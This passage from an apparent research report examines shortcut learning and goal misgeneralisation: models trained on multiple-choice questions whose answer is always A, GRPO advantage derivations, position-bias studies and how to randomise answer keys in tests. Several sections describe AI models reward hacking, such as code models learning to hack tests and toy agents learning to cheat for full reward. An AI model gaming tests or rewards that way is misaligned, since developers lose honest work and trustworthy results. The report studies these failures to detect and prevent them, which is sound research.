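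Readers of the post raised several objections. One was that training and testing did differ, because the researchers filtered hacks out of the training answers but not the test answers. The filter applied to answers and only indirectly to problems, so it does not restore a tie between honest code and hacks. It could still have changed the mix of problems, since a problem drops out if the model hacks it every time. Sampling ten answers per problem reduced this effect but may not have eliminated it.

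Another reader doubted that the training set was free of hacks, because a language model had checked it. The set had only 146 examples, and Azarbal had looked through many of them and removed two or three hacks that the model had missed. Others suggested training on the code alone, without the reasoning. The researchers agreed that this would be informative. Without that experiment, the evidence that the reasoning caused the increase remains indirect.

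How to interpret the result also depends on what counts as an output. Every training example deserved approval if the output is only the final code, but if it includes the reasoning, approving some examples was a mistake because they contained plans the developers would not have wanted to encourage. The training method matters too, because the model imitated a fixed set of texts, whereas in reinforcement learning with an accurate grader it would lose reward each time it produced a hack. One reader proposed adding a reinforcement learning stage with such a grader to see whether the hacking would persist.

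A follow-up paper, *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, reports that reversing the direction of the instruction change between sampling and training can reduce this kind of behaviour. This makes it more plausible that the mismatch between the two prompts caused the original effect.

### Whether "always choose A" is a goal

A model that always chooses A has clearly learned the wrong policy, but it is less clear that this policy counts as a goal. Shah and colleagues looked for examples that met three criteria.

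**Misgeneralisation** means that a model behaves well in training and then badly in new situations, without any further training in between. A model that always chooses A meets this criterion once the right option is no longer A.

In this failure, the model shows **robust capabilities**, meaning that it visibly keeps clear abilities in the new situation. If it writes out correct arithmetic before choosing A, it can still do the problem. If it writes only "A", nobody can tell from the answer whether it can. Shah and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if developers can quickly tune it to do the task well, compared with training from scratch. To test this, one could prompt the model differently or train it on a few shuffled questions and see how fast it recovers.

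**An attributable goal** means that the model scores close to the best possible on some non-trivial task. This is the difficult condition, because running to the end of a CoinRun level takes skill, while a one-line program can choose A.

After seeing worked examples with two unknowns, Gopher correctly handled expressions with one or three, but when given 6 + 2, it first asked "What's 6?" Shah and colleagues describe its goal as asking questions and then computing the expression. Gopher's arithmetic determined its final answer. This is not true of a model that could similarly be described as working out the answer and then choosing A, because its arithmetic has no effect on its choice.

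The formal definition in the same paper is looser. It requires that the model could achieve the intended goal in the new situation, and that its behaviour does not fit that goal but fits another, which may be trivial. A model that always chooses A but can still solve the problems satisfies this definition. It probably would not count under the approach of Langosco and colleagues, since a fixed rule explains the behaviour at least as well as a goal does.

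"Shortcut" is the safer word, because it implies nothing about goals or remaining abilities. The choice of word doesn't change the argument about tied rewards.

### What score counts as failure

Definitions of goal misgeneralisation usually require the model to do badly in the new situation, without specifying how badly. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) observe that neither Langosco and colleagues nor Shah and colleagues formally define a low score. Marklund and colleagues review several values that researchers compare performance against, including the best and worst possible results and the results of acting randomly and of doing nothing.

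On multiple-choice questions, these comparisons can lead to different conclusions. If the right option is equally often at each of four positions, the best possible score is 1 and the worst is 0. A model that guesses at random scores 0.25 on average, and so does one that always chooses A. The score alone therefore does not distinguish guessing from a fixed preference for A, although only a model with that preference has learned the confound.

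Marklund and colleagues argue that falling short of the best possible result need not be harmful, and use the outcome without any agent as the threshold for harm. For a trained model, the closest equivalent to that threshold is the same model before training. Suppose a model scores 0.40 on a position-randomised test, which is better than guessing, after training in which the right answer was always A. The training did harm if the model scored 0.60 beforehand, but helped if it scored 0.30, although perhaps much less than it could have. A copy trained on the same questions with the answers shuffled would show how much of the shortfall came from always putting the right answer at A.

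The table sorts the main cases by the two questions about training and by what the system did afterwards. The last row describes a model that has learned to answer A every time.

| Case | Was the reward ever wrong in training? | Did training inputs separate the policies? | Behaviour in the new situation or at test | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race | yes | yes | circles for points and scores highly | reward misspecification |
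| InstructGPT and theft | unclear | probably few | gives detailed advice | undecided |
| CoinRun, coin always at the end | no | no | goes to the end and ignores the coin | goal misgeneralisation with strict underidentification |
| Monster Gridworld, 25-step training | no | yes, but rarely | keeps collecting shields | goal misgeneralisation with weak identification |
| Spheres with an anti-expert | no | no | follows the partner to wrong spheres | goal misgeneralisation |
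| Spheres with a flipped view | no | no | gets stuck | lost ability |
| Honest code without the hacking instruction | no, if only the final code counts | yes, on every problem | hacks more often | neither a tie nor lost ability; probably learned from the reasoning |
| Always-A training | no | no | chooses A wherever the right option is | shortcut; also goal misgeneralisation on the looser definition if the model can still solve the problems |

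## What decides which policy is learned

If the correct answer to every training question is A, a model that solves the questions earns the same reward as one that always answers A. Which of the two training produces therefore depends on other things: the starting model, the features it can easily pick up, the rule that turns rewards into updates, and chance.

In always-A training, solving the questions gets as much reward as the shortcut of answering A only if the model makes no mistakes. A model that can solve 80% of the questions gets an average reward of 0.8 by solving and 1 by answering A.

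### One question under GRPO

Suppose a model answers the clips question eight times and chooses A, the right option, six times. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each A answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.75) / 0.43, or about +0.58. Each of the two wrong answers has an advantage of about −1.73, so the update makes A more likely.

If all eight answers are A, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. The question then adds nothing to the update except the penalty for moving away from the reference model. If the model got to this point by always answering A, the reward no longer pushes it towards doing the arithmetic.

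*Goldilocks RL* (2026) gives the general formula for an answer's advantage when rewards are 0 or 1. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, an answer with reward r has an advantage of (r − p) / √(p(1 − p)). The resulting update contains the factor √(p(1 − p)), which is largest when the model is right half the time and shrinks to zero as the model approaches being always right or always wrong.

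### A preference for A shared by all questions

Each training question needs different arithmetic, but a preference for the letter A works on all of them. The following derivation, which is original to this report, shows how that preference changes under always-A and shuffled training.

Suppose the model scores each option and converts the scores to probabilities with softmax, which makes each option's probability proportional to e raised to its score. Let b be a number the model adds to option A's score on every question, and let p be the resulting probability of A. As b increases, p rises at the rate p(1 − p), and the probability pⱼ of any other option j falls at the rate p · pⱼ.

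In always-A training, the average reward on a question is p, so its gradient with respect to b is p(1 − p). This is positive whenever p is strictly between 0 and 1, so every such question pushes b up. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which turns the gradient into √(p(1 − p)) if the groups of answers are large. With groups of eight, some groups give no update because all their rewards are equal.

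| Probability of A | Gradient p(1 − p) | Gradient after GRPO's division | Groups of eight with unequal rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 90% |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 99% |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 90% |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 57% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 8% |

In shuffled training, a model that cannot solve the questions gets a quarter of them right whatever letter it prefers, so changing b cannot change its average reward. The gradient of expected reward with respect to b is p(1 − p) when the right option is A, and −p · pⱼ when it is another option j. Over the three other options, these gradients add up to −p(1 − p). Since each letter is right equally often, the average gradient is zero, though individual updates still move b up or down at random.

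GRPO's division changes this result slightly. The average push is still zero if the model chooses all four letters equally often, but if the model already favours A, the average push is back towards balance. With probabilities of 0.7 for A and 0.1 for each other letter, the average push is about −0.06.

A model that can partly solve the questions gets such a push even without the division. Suppose it favours the right option three to one over each wrong option, and a preference for A then doubles A's odds. The average push on b in shuffled training is about −0.04, because the preference loses more reward on questions with the answer elsewhere than it gains on questions with the answer at A.

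A real network has no separate number b. Its updates change many parameters at once, and some of those changes may improve its arithmetic. The derivation therefore gives the direction of one pressure but does not predict the final policy.

Because b affects every question, its growth carries over to questions outside the training set. *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (2024) analyses this kind of carry-over in more detail, for controllers of systems that change according to linear equations, with a cost that depends on squared quantities. Several controllers can have the lowest possible cost from the starting states used in training and yet behave differently when the system starts in other states. The paper proves that with policy gradient, the family of methods that includes GRPO, good control does not carry over to new starting states if training explores too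 little. With enough exploration, it carries over partly or perfectly, depending on the cost.

Exploration helps in that setting because the system's actions take it to new states. In always-A training, a model can explore by choosing B, C or D, but this never takes it to a question where one of those letters is right.

### Whether good solvers are spared

The derivation predicts that a strong solver should be less likely to learn the shortcut. If a model gives the right option a probability of 0.97 and each wrong option 0.01, the push on b at the start of always-A training is about 0.03. For a weaker model that gives them 0.40 and 0.20, the push is about 0.24, or eight times as large. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, the values are 0.17 and 0.49, so the weaker model's push is only about three times as large.

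The strong model also needs a larger b before A becomes as likely as the right option. If the right option is C, b must reach about 4.6 for the strong model but only 0.7 for the weak one.

This fits only part of the evidence. In the always-A experiment, the larger Qwen2.5 models kept their accuracy, but Llama 3.1-8B scored only 31%, compared with 82% after shuffled training. Mishra and colleagues conclude that scale alone does not determine how susceptible a model is.

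Their training schedule may explain this. The models first learned to give only a letter, then to give the letter followed by reasoning, and in the last stage to reason before answering. A model that relies on written working to solve a problem may have been a weak solver in the first two stages. This is a guess, and it does not explain why the same stages left the larger Qwen2.5 models largely unharmed. Training the models from the start to reason before answering would test it.

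The experiments on irrelevant cues for tools contradict the prediction more strongly. Yang and colleagues found that a cue led agents to use a tool unnecessarily only if they had already learned to use that tool reliably. The rate of unnecessary calls rose by as much as 39%, and the effect was much stronger when the cue and the tool were related in meaning.

This may be because the two shortcuts require different levels of skill. Choosing A takes no skill, so even a weak model earns reward by doing it. Calling a search tool earns reward only if the agent can use the results, so an agent without that skill is unlikely to learn to connect the cue with the tool. Ability can therefore keep a model from learning one shortcut but be necessary for learning another.

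### The starting point

When two ways of answering earn the same reward, a small initial difference in their probabilities can grow. Geodesic, a research group, shows this in a toy model with three actions, two of which earn the same high reward. Training raises an action's score in proportion to its probability times its advantage. The two good actions have equal advantages, so the one that starts more likely gets the larger update.

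Suppose the two good actions earn 1 and have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, while the third earns 0. The average reward is 0.4, so both good actions have an advantage of 0.6. Their updates are 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, which increases the likelier action's lead. Geodesic proves that in the idealised case of continuous updates, the ratio of the larger probability to the smaller keeps rising as long as a worse action remains possible. Barzdukas and colleagues had proved this earlier.

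The post also considers unequal rewards, with a model that can complete 80% of its tasks honestly but can always get full reward by cheating. If honest attempts and cheating start out equally likely, training leads to cheating. If cheating starts out rare, the model first learns to do the tasks honestly, but enough further training still leads to cheating. A model that solves 80% of always-A questions is in the same position, so a good start may only delay the shortcut. Geodesic warns that its toy models do not prove that language models behave this way. The toy models use an update rule that matches GRPO only if GRPO makes a single update per batch and does not divide by the standard deviation.

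The starting point also matters in a more general analysis of GRPO. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) derives a formula for the best policy after each round of training, which depends on the reference policy, the previous policy and the previous policy's success rate. Under mild assumptions, the success rate settles above that of the reference model. This guarantee concerns how often the model answers training questions correctly, so it holds whether the model improves by solving them or by choosing A.

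Earlier training can leave preferences that later training does not remove. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Each agent had either one goal, such as a red cross, or two goals in successive stages of 3 million steps each. The main analysis covered 108 such training pipelines. Brown and Young then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first. Some objects had colours or shapes that never appeared in training.

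The agents chose fairly consistently between two such objects, although their training never required them to make that choice. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating, and fitted the scores to some of the pairs. In 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

Agents usually went for objects that shared a feature with their training goal, and shape mattered more than colour. When agents were trained in two stages with a different goal in each, a feature of the first goal kept its influence after the second stage, even if the second goal lacked it. If the two goals shared a feature, that feature became more influential and the agent learned less about the second goal's new feature. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change the agent's choices considerably.

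Brown and Young also built a model to predict the agents' choices from their training history. It describes an agent with a few numbers, such as how strongly it values each feature, and simulates how those numbers change as training increases reward. The model predicted the choices well, including for types of pipeline it had not been fitted to. These were small agents in simple mazes, but the results suggest that a final training stage with perfectly balanced data may not erase what agents learned in an earlier, unbalanced stage.

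### Features that are easy to pick up

Position is an easy feature for many models to use. The main experiments on this were run between 2020 and 2023, on models far smaller than current ones. Their results are best treated as historical, since the numbers may not hold for current models.

*Look at the First Sentence* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2020) studied models that answer a question by marking words in a passage. In SQuAD, a standard collection of such questions, 28,263 of the 87,599 training questions have their answer in the first sentence. Ko and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, on only those questions. All the labels were correct, but the answer's position was a confound, as in always-A training.

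F1 measures how far the words a model marks overlap with the right answer. The model's F1 score was 37.48% on SQuAD's ordinary development set, compared with 85.06% for a model trained on a random sample of the same size. It scored 85.81% on questions with the answer in the first sentence and 12.12% on the others. When the researchers shuffled the sentences in the training passages, the overall score rose to 81.90%, although they warn that a model cannot learn to reason across sentences properly from scrambled text.

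A position shortcut can also win against other shortcuts. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, selected training questions on which three shortcuts all worked:

- look in the first sentence
- look in the sentence most similar to the question
- look for the only name or number of the right type, such as the only date

They then tested the models on questions where only one of the three shortcuts worked. The models did best when the first-sentence shortcut worked, and their scores on those questions rose sharply in the first few hundred training steps. But the models had learned a mixture, since they also did better when one of the other shortcuts worked than when none did.

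For multiple-choice questions, Shinoda and colleagues compared two other shortcuts. One was to choose an option containing a word that often appeared in right answers, such as "and" in one collection of exam questions. The other was to choose the option that shared the largest proportion of its words with the passage and question. The models relied on shared words early in training but ended up relying more on words common in right answers. They did not test whether models preferred a letter such as A, so their evidence on position comes only from passages.

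To measure how easy a shortcut is to learn, the researchers trained models on growing portions of data in which only that shortcut worked, and added up the errors in predicting each next portion. The total, measured in bits, is lower when a model learns the shortcut quickly. For BERT on a collection called NaturalQuestions, the total was about 6,300 bits for position, 12,200 for the most similar sentence and 11,800 for the right type. The models mostly preferred the shortcuts with lower totals.

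The preferred shortcuts also tended to lie in deeper and flatter regions of the loss surface, which is the training error as a function of the model's parameters. In a flat region, many parameter settings near a shortcut perform about as well as the shortcut itself.

RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but different pretrained parameters, did better on questions where no shortcut worked. On SQuAD, the shortcut of choosing the most similar sentence was also easier for RoBERTa to learn than the position shortcut, at about 3,700 bits against 4,200. How easy a shortcut is to learn therefore depends on the starting model as well as on the data.

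Both studies used labelled answers instead of rewards. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) tested whether the same pattern holds in reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*. They rewarded GPT-2, an early text-generating model, for continuing a film review with positive text if the prompt had a target feature and with negative text if it did not. In one task, the target feature was a rating above 6 out of 10. Throughout training, an irrelevant feature, the word "review", appeared in the same prompts as these ratings.

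Cruz and colleagues measured how easily GPT-2 could detect each feature, a property called extractability. When training always paired the two features, models were more likely to follow the target feature if it was easier to detect than the irrelevant one. If it was harder to detect, they tended to follow the irrelevant feature and earned little reward once the two no longer appeared together. The researchers discarded runs in which the model failed even on prompts with neither feature, and tested only one pair of features at a time.

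Extractability may help explain why a model would learn to choose A. The letter is always the same and appears in the same place, whereas finding 72 takes several steps of arithmetic. None of these studies measured how easily current models can pick up either feature, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### The random seed

Changing only the random seed can change the policy, as D'Amour and colleagues found for models trained on labelled data. In reinforcement learning, the seed can also affect which answers the model samples. In Geodesic's toy model, runs that started with equal probabilities for the two good actions ended up favouring different ones, depending on which they sampled early on. The outcomes varied more with small batches and large updates.

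*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023), an older study of agents in mazes, shows the same effect on a larger scale. It builds on an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line, then gave them a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agents went for the gem, apparently because they had learned to follow colour instead of shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek rebuilt the experiment in a simpler maze and trained more than 1,000 agents.

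The researchers first trained 100 agents with different seeds. Most preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but several had no clear preference. When the line was green instead, many agents preferred it, while others still preferred the gem. Almost all of them could still navigate, so the differences did not come from lost ability.

Computers store an image as three channels, for red, green and blue, and yellow appears in both the red and green channels. An agent can therefore learn to find the yellow line using either one. An agent that relies on the green channel can see a green line but not a red one. On a black background, agents that had to choose between a red and a green line split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference.

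So "the agent follows colour" was too simple a description, although it fitted the original result. The channel explanation is also incomplete, because an agent's preference between the red and green lines accounted for only about 56% of the variation in how often it chose the yellow gem over the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results also differ from those of Brown and Young, whose maze agents relied more on shape. Details such as the objects and backgrounds probably matter.

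Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, some behaved in ways that none of the others did. Only one agent could navigate well but strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Training a model with three seeds, as Mishra and colleagues did, would give about a 0.6% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 500 runs.

### How many counterexamples are enough

The most direct way to prevent a shortcut is to add counterexamples, which are training inputs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Estimates of the share needed in training range from almost none to 90%.

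| Study | Shortcut | Share of counterexamples | Result at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues | go to the end of a CoinRun level | at most 2% | agents went for the coin far more reliably |
| *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* | go to a dish that usually holds the cheese | about 1% | ordinary training led to the cheese |
| *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* | go to the corner where the cheese usually is | about 10% | ordinary training led to the cheese |
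| Cruz and colleagues | follow an irrelevant feature of the prompt | 0% to 50%, depending on the target feature | high reward when only the irrelevant feature was present |
| Shinoda and colleagues | look in the first sentence | 70% | equal scores with and without the shortcut |
| Shinoda and colleagues | choose an option with a telltale word | 80% | equal scores with and without the shortcut |
| Shinoda and colleagues | choose the option with the most shared words | 90% | equal scores with and without the shortcut |

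The studies used different standards of success, which explains part of the range. Equal scores are a demanding standard, and they can be misleading if one group of questions is harder than the other. In SQuAD, about 68% of training questions have their answer outside the first sentence, so the 70% figure is close to the dataset's natural mix.

The studies also seem to disagree on whether easy shortcuts need more counterexamples. Cruz and colleagues found that a model needed more when the target feature was hard to detect compared with the irrelevant one. Their easiest task needed no counterexamples, while the three harder ones needed shares of 1%, 5% and 50%. Shinoda and colleagues found that easier shortcuts needed fewer. For the two hardest shortcuts in passages, a gap remained at almost every share they tried, and they suggest changing the training method as well as the data.

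Adding one kind of counterexample may not be enough. Cruz and colleagues added prompts with only the irrelevant feature, then tested models on prompts with only the target feature. The added prompts reliably helped in the rating task, but results were mixed in most of the other tasks. In one task with many counterexamples, the model began writing negative reviews whatever the prompt contained.

In multiple-choice training, a few counterexamples may not stop a model from learning to always answer A. If a share x of the questions have their answer outside A, always answering A scores 1 − x. For a model that can solve 80% of the questions, solving therefore scores higher only if x is above 20%. Even then, the model could solve what it can and answer A to the rest. If difficulty does not depend on the answer's position, A is more likely to be right on an unsolved question than a random choice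 among the four letters until x reaches 75%. Shuffling the answers sets x to 75%, which removes the incentive to favour A.

### Other ways to train

Developers who know the confound can also change how the model learns from it. Ko and colleagues built a simple second model that predicted the answer's position from its frequency in the training data, without reading the passage. During training, they combined its predictions with BERT's, so that BERT gained little by learning the same pattern. They then tested BERT alone. The method raised BERT's overall score from 37.48% to 81.64%, although every training answer was still in the first sentence.

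The result depended on how Ko and colleagues combined the two models. Multiplying their probabilities raised the score only to 42.24%, while the successful version learned how much weight to give the position model on each question. In always-A training, a second model that always predicted A would get every answer right, so the method could leave the main model very little to learn from. Ko and colleagues avoided this problem because a first sentence contains many words, and the main model still had to find the right ones.

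Another approach keeps several possible goals open instead of settling on one during training. In *CoinRun*, the 2023 paper on the moved coin, an agent first learned from ordinary levels with the coin at the end. It then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without reward, and an algorithm called ACE produced two hypotheses about what the reward had been for. One matched reaching the coin, and the other reaching the right-hand end.

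The researchers tried two ways of using the hypotheses. In the first, an agent pursued the average of the two hypotheses and collected the coin in 65.42% of test levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. In the second, a person looked at a picture representing each hypothesis and picked the right one. The agent then trained on the new kind of level, using its own estimate of the reward, and collected the coin in 71.70% of levels.

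Unlike the standard agent, both agents had access to levels with moved coins before the test, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of keeping two hypotheses. The algorithm is proprietary to Aligned AI, where some of the researchers work. Still, the experiment shows that little human input may be needed once the two goals are visible. For a model trained on always-A questions, the equivalent would be to show someone the clips question with 72 at C and ask whether C or A should be rewarded.

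*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* describes methods that use regret to find an agent's worst levels. Regret is the gap between the best possible reward on a level and the reward the agent earns there. On the original clips question, the policy "choose A" has a regret of 0. If 72 is moved to C, the policy earns 0 out of a possible 1, so its regret is 1. The solver has a regret of 0 in both cases.

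Regret-based training tries to minimise the agent's worst regret instead of maximising its average reward. An opponent chooses the levels with the highest regret, and the agent trains on them. The paper proves that if this process gets within ε of the best result, the agent's average reward is within ε of the maximum on any mix of the available levels. This rules out a policy that does well in training but fails badly on those levels.

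In practice, the methods have to find such levels and estimate the regret. One method stores levels where the agent seems to do badly and retrains on them. Another does the same but also makes small edits to the stored levels. With exact regret values, the editing method worked in all three games tested, even when only one level in 100,000 separated the two goals. With estimated values, it did worse than ordinary training in a game with keys and chests, because the agent rarely earned a high reward by chance and the method underestimated how much reward was possible.

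With a strict tie, only the editing method could still succeed, and only if its edits created levels that separate the goals, for example by moving the cheese away from the corner. For questions whose answer is always A, the necessary edit is to swap two options and update the answer key, which is easy once someone suspects that position matters. When nobody knows the confound, it is hard to find a set of edits broad enough to break it while keeping the reward correct.

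## Why answer positions must be randomised at test time

If the right answer to every training question is A, the reward cannot distinguish a model that solves the questions from one that always answers A. Testing on new questions does not help if their right answer is also always A. On such a test, a model that always answers A even outscores one that solves the questions but makes some mistakes. Developers often save several versions of a model during training and keep the one that scores best on held-out questions, so if the right answer to all of those questions is A, they will keep a version that always answers A over one that makes mistakes while solving them.

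A test can tell the two policies apart only if it breaks the link between position and correctness. If the right option is equally likely to be at any of the four letters, always choosing A is right a quarter of the time, and the chance that it is right ten times in a row is about one in a million. A short test is therefore enough to detect a model that always chooses A, but models that follow the shortcut only some of the time are harder to detect.

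### Five ways to place the right answer

The table gives the scores of three policies on five test designs.

| Where the test puts the right answer | Perfect solver | Always A | Always D |
|---|---|---|---|
| always at A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| never at A, equally often at B, C and D | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| always at D | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| at a random letter | 1 | 1/4 on average | 1/4 on average |
| at each letter in turn, by showing every question in four rotations | 1 | exactly 1/4 | exactly 1/4 |

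The second and third designs are useful for testing a suspected preference for A, because they give that shortcut a score of 0, but they reward other preferences. A test with every answer at D gives full marks to a model that always chooses D, and a test with no answers at A rewards a model for avoiding A. Random placement gives neither preference an advantage.

The last design shows the clips question four times, rotating the options so that each appears once at each letter. The first version lists 72, 24, 96, 144, the second lists 24, 96, 144, 72, and so on. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) used these rotations in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* to avoid testing all 24 possible orders. Rotations also allow a stricter score that counts a question only if the model gets all four versions right. A model that always chooses A scores 0 on this measure, while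 a perfect solver still scores 1.

If only overall accuracy matters, a single run may be enough, provided the correct answers are spread roughly evenly across positions. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the correct answer to each of the four positions in turn. The average accuracy across the four runs was very close to that of a single run with the original, roughly balanced answer key.

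Reordering the options breaks some questions. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (Hanna and Feng, 2026) tested models on 1,140 questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Of these, 78 had an option such as "all of the above", which may stop making sense if it moves to the top of the list. That option was the right answer in 41 of the 78, and in 37 of those 41 it was at D. On such a test, a low score when the right answer is at D may come from the type of question rather than a bias against the letter. The GSM8K questions avoid this problem because their options are numbers.

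### Why uniform placement is the safest

Call a policy position-only if it picks a letter without using the question or the content of the options. Let q_A, q_B, q_C and q_D be the probabilities that it picks each letter, and let p_A, p_B, p_C and p_D be the probabilities that the test puts the right option there. If the test draws the position independently of the question, the policy's expected score is

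p_A · q_A + p_B · q_B + p_C · q_C + p_D · q_D.

The best placement follows in three steps:

1. The q values add up to 1, so the score is a weighted average of the p values. An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so no position-only policy can score more than the largest p.
2. A policy that always picks the likeliest letter scores exactly the largest p, so this limit is also the best score that a position-only policy can get.
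3. The four p values add up to 1, so the largest is at least 1/4. It equals 1/4 only if all four are equal.

Uniform placement therefore minimises the highest score a position-only policy can get. All such policies then score the same, because the sum is 1/4 whatever the q values are. With k options, the score is 1/k.

Some real exams have uneven answer keys. In Vietnam's national school-leaving exam, some questions consist of four statements to mark as true or false, which allows 16 answer patterns. According to *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026), someone who gave the most frequent pattern for every such question would get 14.5% of them fully right, compared with 6.25% if the key were perfectly balanced.

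Adding up a model's accuracies with the right answer in each position gives a check on whether it uses the content of the options at all. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) showed models only the answer options for legal questions and put the right answer in each of the four positions in turn. If a model ignores what the options say, its accuracy with the right answer at a given letter equals the rate at which it picks that letter, so the four accuracies add up to 1. A sum well above 1 would mean that the model was getting something from the content. Nova Pro's accuracies added up to 1.085, an average of 0.271, which the study could not distinguish from the chance rate of 0.25, even though the model clearly preferred some positions.

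An alternative is to put the correct answer less often in the positions a model prefers, as *SCOPE* (2025) does after measuring how often the model picks each position. Suppose a model with no knowledge picks A 70% of the time and each other letter 10% of the time. If the test places the correct answer in each position with probability inversely proportional to these rates, it is at A in about 5% of questions and at each other letter in about 32%. The model then scores about 0.13, instead of the 0.25 it would score with uniformly random positions. But a model that always picked D would score about 0.32 on the same test, so a test tailored to one model is unfair for comparing several.

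### Random keys and balanced keys

A test designer can also balance the key, so that each letter is right equally often, instead of drawing each position at random. Bar-Hillel and Attali (2002) argue against balancing in *Seek Whence*, which is about exams taken by people. Question writers tend to put the right answer in a middle position, up to three or four times as often as at either end, and exam producers used balancing to correct this. For example, Israel's university entrance test had unwritten rules that in a section of 25 four-option questions, each letter had to be right between four and nine times, and never more than three times in a row.

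Rules like these create patterns that a candidate can exploit. Bar-Hillel and Attali describe a simple strategy in which candidates answer the questions they know, count how often they have used each letter, and give the rarest letter for all the rest. In simulations on ten published SATs, the American college admission test, this added 10 to 16 points to the verbal score compared with guessing at random. With a random key, any guess based on position is right with probability 1/k, so no such strategy works. The producers of the Israeli test switched to random keys in 1999 because of this work. In *Scoring and Keying Multiple Choice Tests* (2004), Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Attali called balancing irrational, given that randomisation was available.

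The objection is weaker for language models if each question comes in a separate prompt, because the model then has no record of its earlier answers and cannot work out which letter is due. It applies in full if a prompt contains many questions. Balancing also removes chance variation in how often the right answer is A, which can matter a great deal in a small test.

### Reading accuracy and the option-A rate together

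On a position-randomised test, one needs both the accuracy and the option-A rate (the share of questions on which the model selects A) to distinguish a model that guesses from one that always chooses A.

Counting how often a model chooses each letter can overstate its preference for one, because that letter may be the right answer more often than the others. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a question-answering system that got 84% of 50 test questions right but chose D 22 times, about twice as often as chance would suggest. Its developers suspected a preference for D, so they asked each question again with the options in other orders and took a majority vote. This raised accuracy to 92%, but the system still chose D 20 times. Only four answers were now wrong, so at least 16 of those 20 choices were right. In a uniform key, D would be the right answer only 12 or 13 times, so part of the apparent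 preference came from the key. Zheng and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the model's accuracy (recall) on questions with the right answer at A, at B and so on.

A simple model shows how the two numbers fit together. Suppose a model picks A blindly with probability s. Otherwise it tries to solve the question, succeeds with probability c, and spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options. On a position-randomised test, its attempts at solving land on each letter a quarter of the time, and its blind choices are right a quarter of the time. This gives

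option-A rate = s + (1 − s)/4

accuracy = s/4 + (1 − s) · c.

In the experiment by Mishra and colleagues, Llama 3.1-8B had an option-A rate of 0.94 and an accuracy of 0.31 after always-A training. The first equation then gives s = 0.92, and substituting this into the second gives c = 1.0. Taken literally, these values mean that the model picks A blindly on 92% of questions and solves all the others.

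The data support the value of s well, but not that of c. When s is 0.92, raising c from 0 to 1 raises accuracy only from 0.23 to 0.31, because the model tries to solve only about 11 of the 135 test questions. Rounding the published figures to two decimals leaves c anywhere between about 0.88 and 1.14, and chance adds much more uncertainty. The standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is about 0.04 for accuracy and nearly 0.5 for c. In a single run of this size, even an accuracy of 0.31 is not clearly above the 0.25 expected from blind choices.

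Most of the error in c comes from chance variation in how often each letter is the right answer. If A is correct slightly more often than expected, accuracy rises, and the rise appears in the equations as solving. If the true value of c were 0.82, the model's accuracy after shuffled training, an answer key with nearly equal numbers of each letter would reduce the standard error of c from about 0.47 to about 0.14 with the same 135 questions.

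Another ambiguity would remain even with a larger test. Suppose a model can solve 8% of the questions and answers A to all the rest. Its option-A rate is 0.08/4 + 0.92 = 0.94 and its accuracy is 0.08 + 0.92/4 = 0.31, which are the same two figures. They are therefore consistent with both a model that can solve every question but usually overrides its answer and a model that can solve almost none and answers A otherwise.

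Testing each question with the right answer in each of the four positions could help separate these explanations. If the model can solve only a fixed 8% of the questions, it gets those right in all four versions. If it overrides its answer at random each time, it gets only about one question in 2,000 right in all four, because it has to avoid the override in each of the three versions where the override would pick a wrong answer. But if the overriding depends on the question, the two explanations could again give the same results.

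### How many questions a test needs

A small test is enough to detect a strong shortcut. The next table shows how many independent questions a test needs to detect a given s from the option-A rate alone. It assumes random placement, a comparison with the 25% expected of an unbiased model, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection (80% power).

| Share of blind A choices, s | Expected option-A rate | Questions needed |
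|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.29 | about 1,075 |
| 0.10 | 0.33 | about 275 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | about 70 |
| 0.30 | 0.48 | about 30 |

By this calculation, a test with 135 questions has 80% power only if s is about 0.14 or more, so it can easily miss a weak shortcut.

Accuracy is a less sensitive measure. For a model that would otherwise solve 80% of the questions, an s of 0.10 lowers accuracy to 74.5%. Detecting that drop takes about 440 questions, even if the tester knows that the accuracy should have been exactly 80%.

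A question that is hard with its answers in one order is usually hard in the other orders too, so four rotations of one question do not count as four independent questions. Hanna and Feng therefore resampled whole questions, with all their rotations, when they estimated the uncertainty of their results.

### Preferences that models have without always-A training

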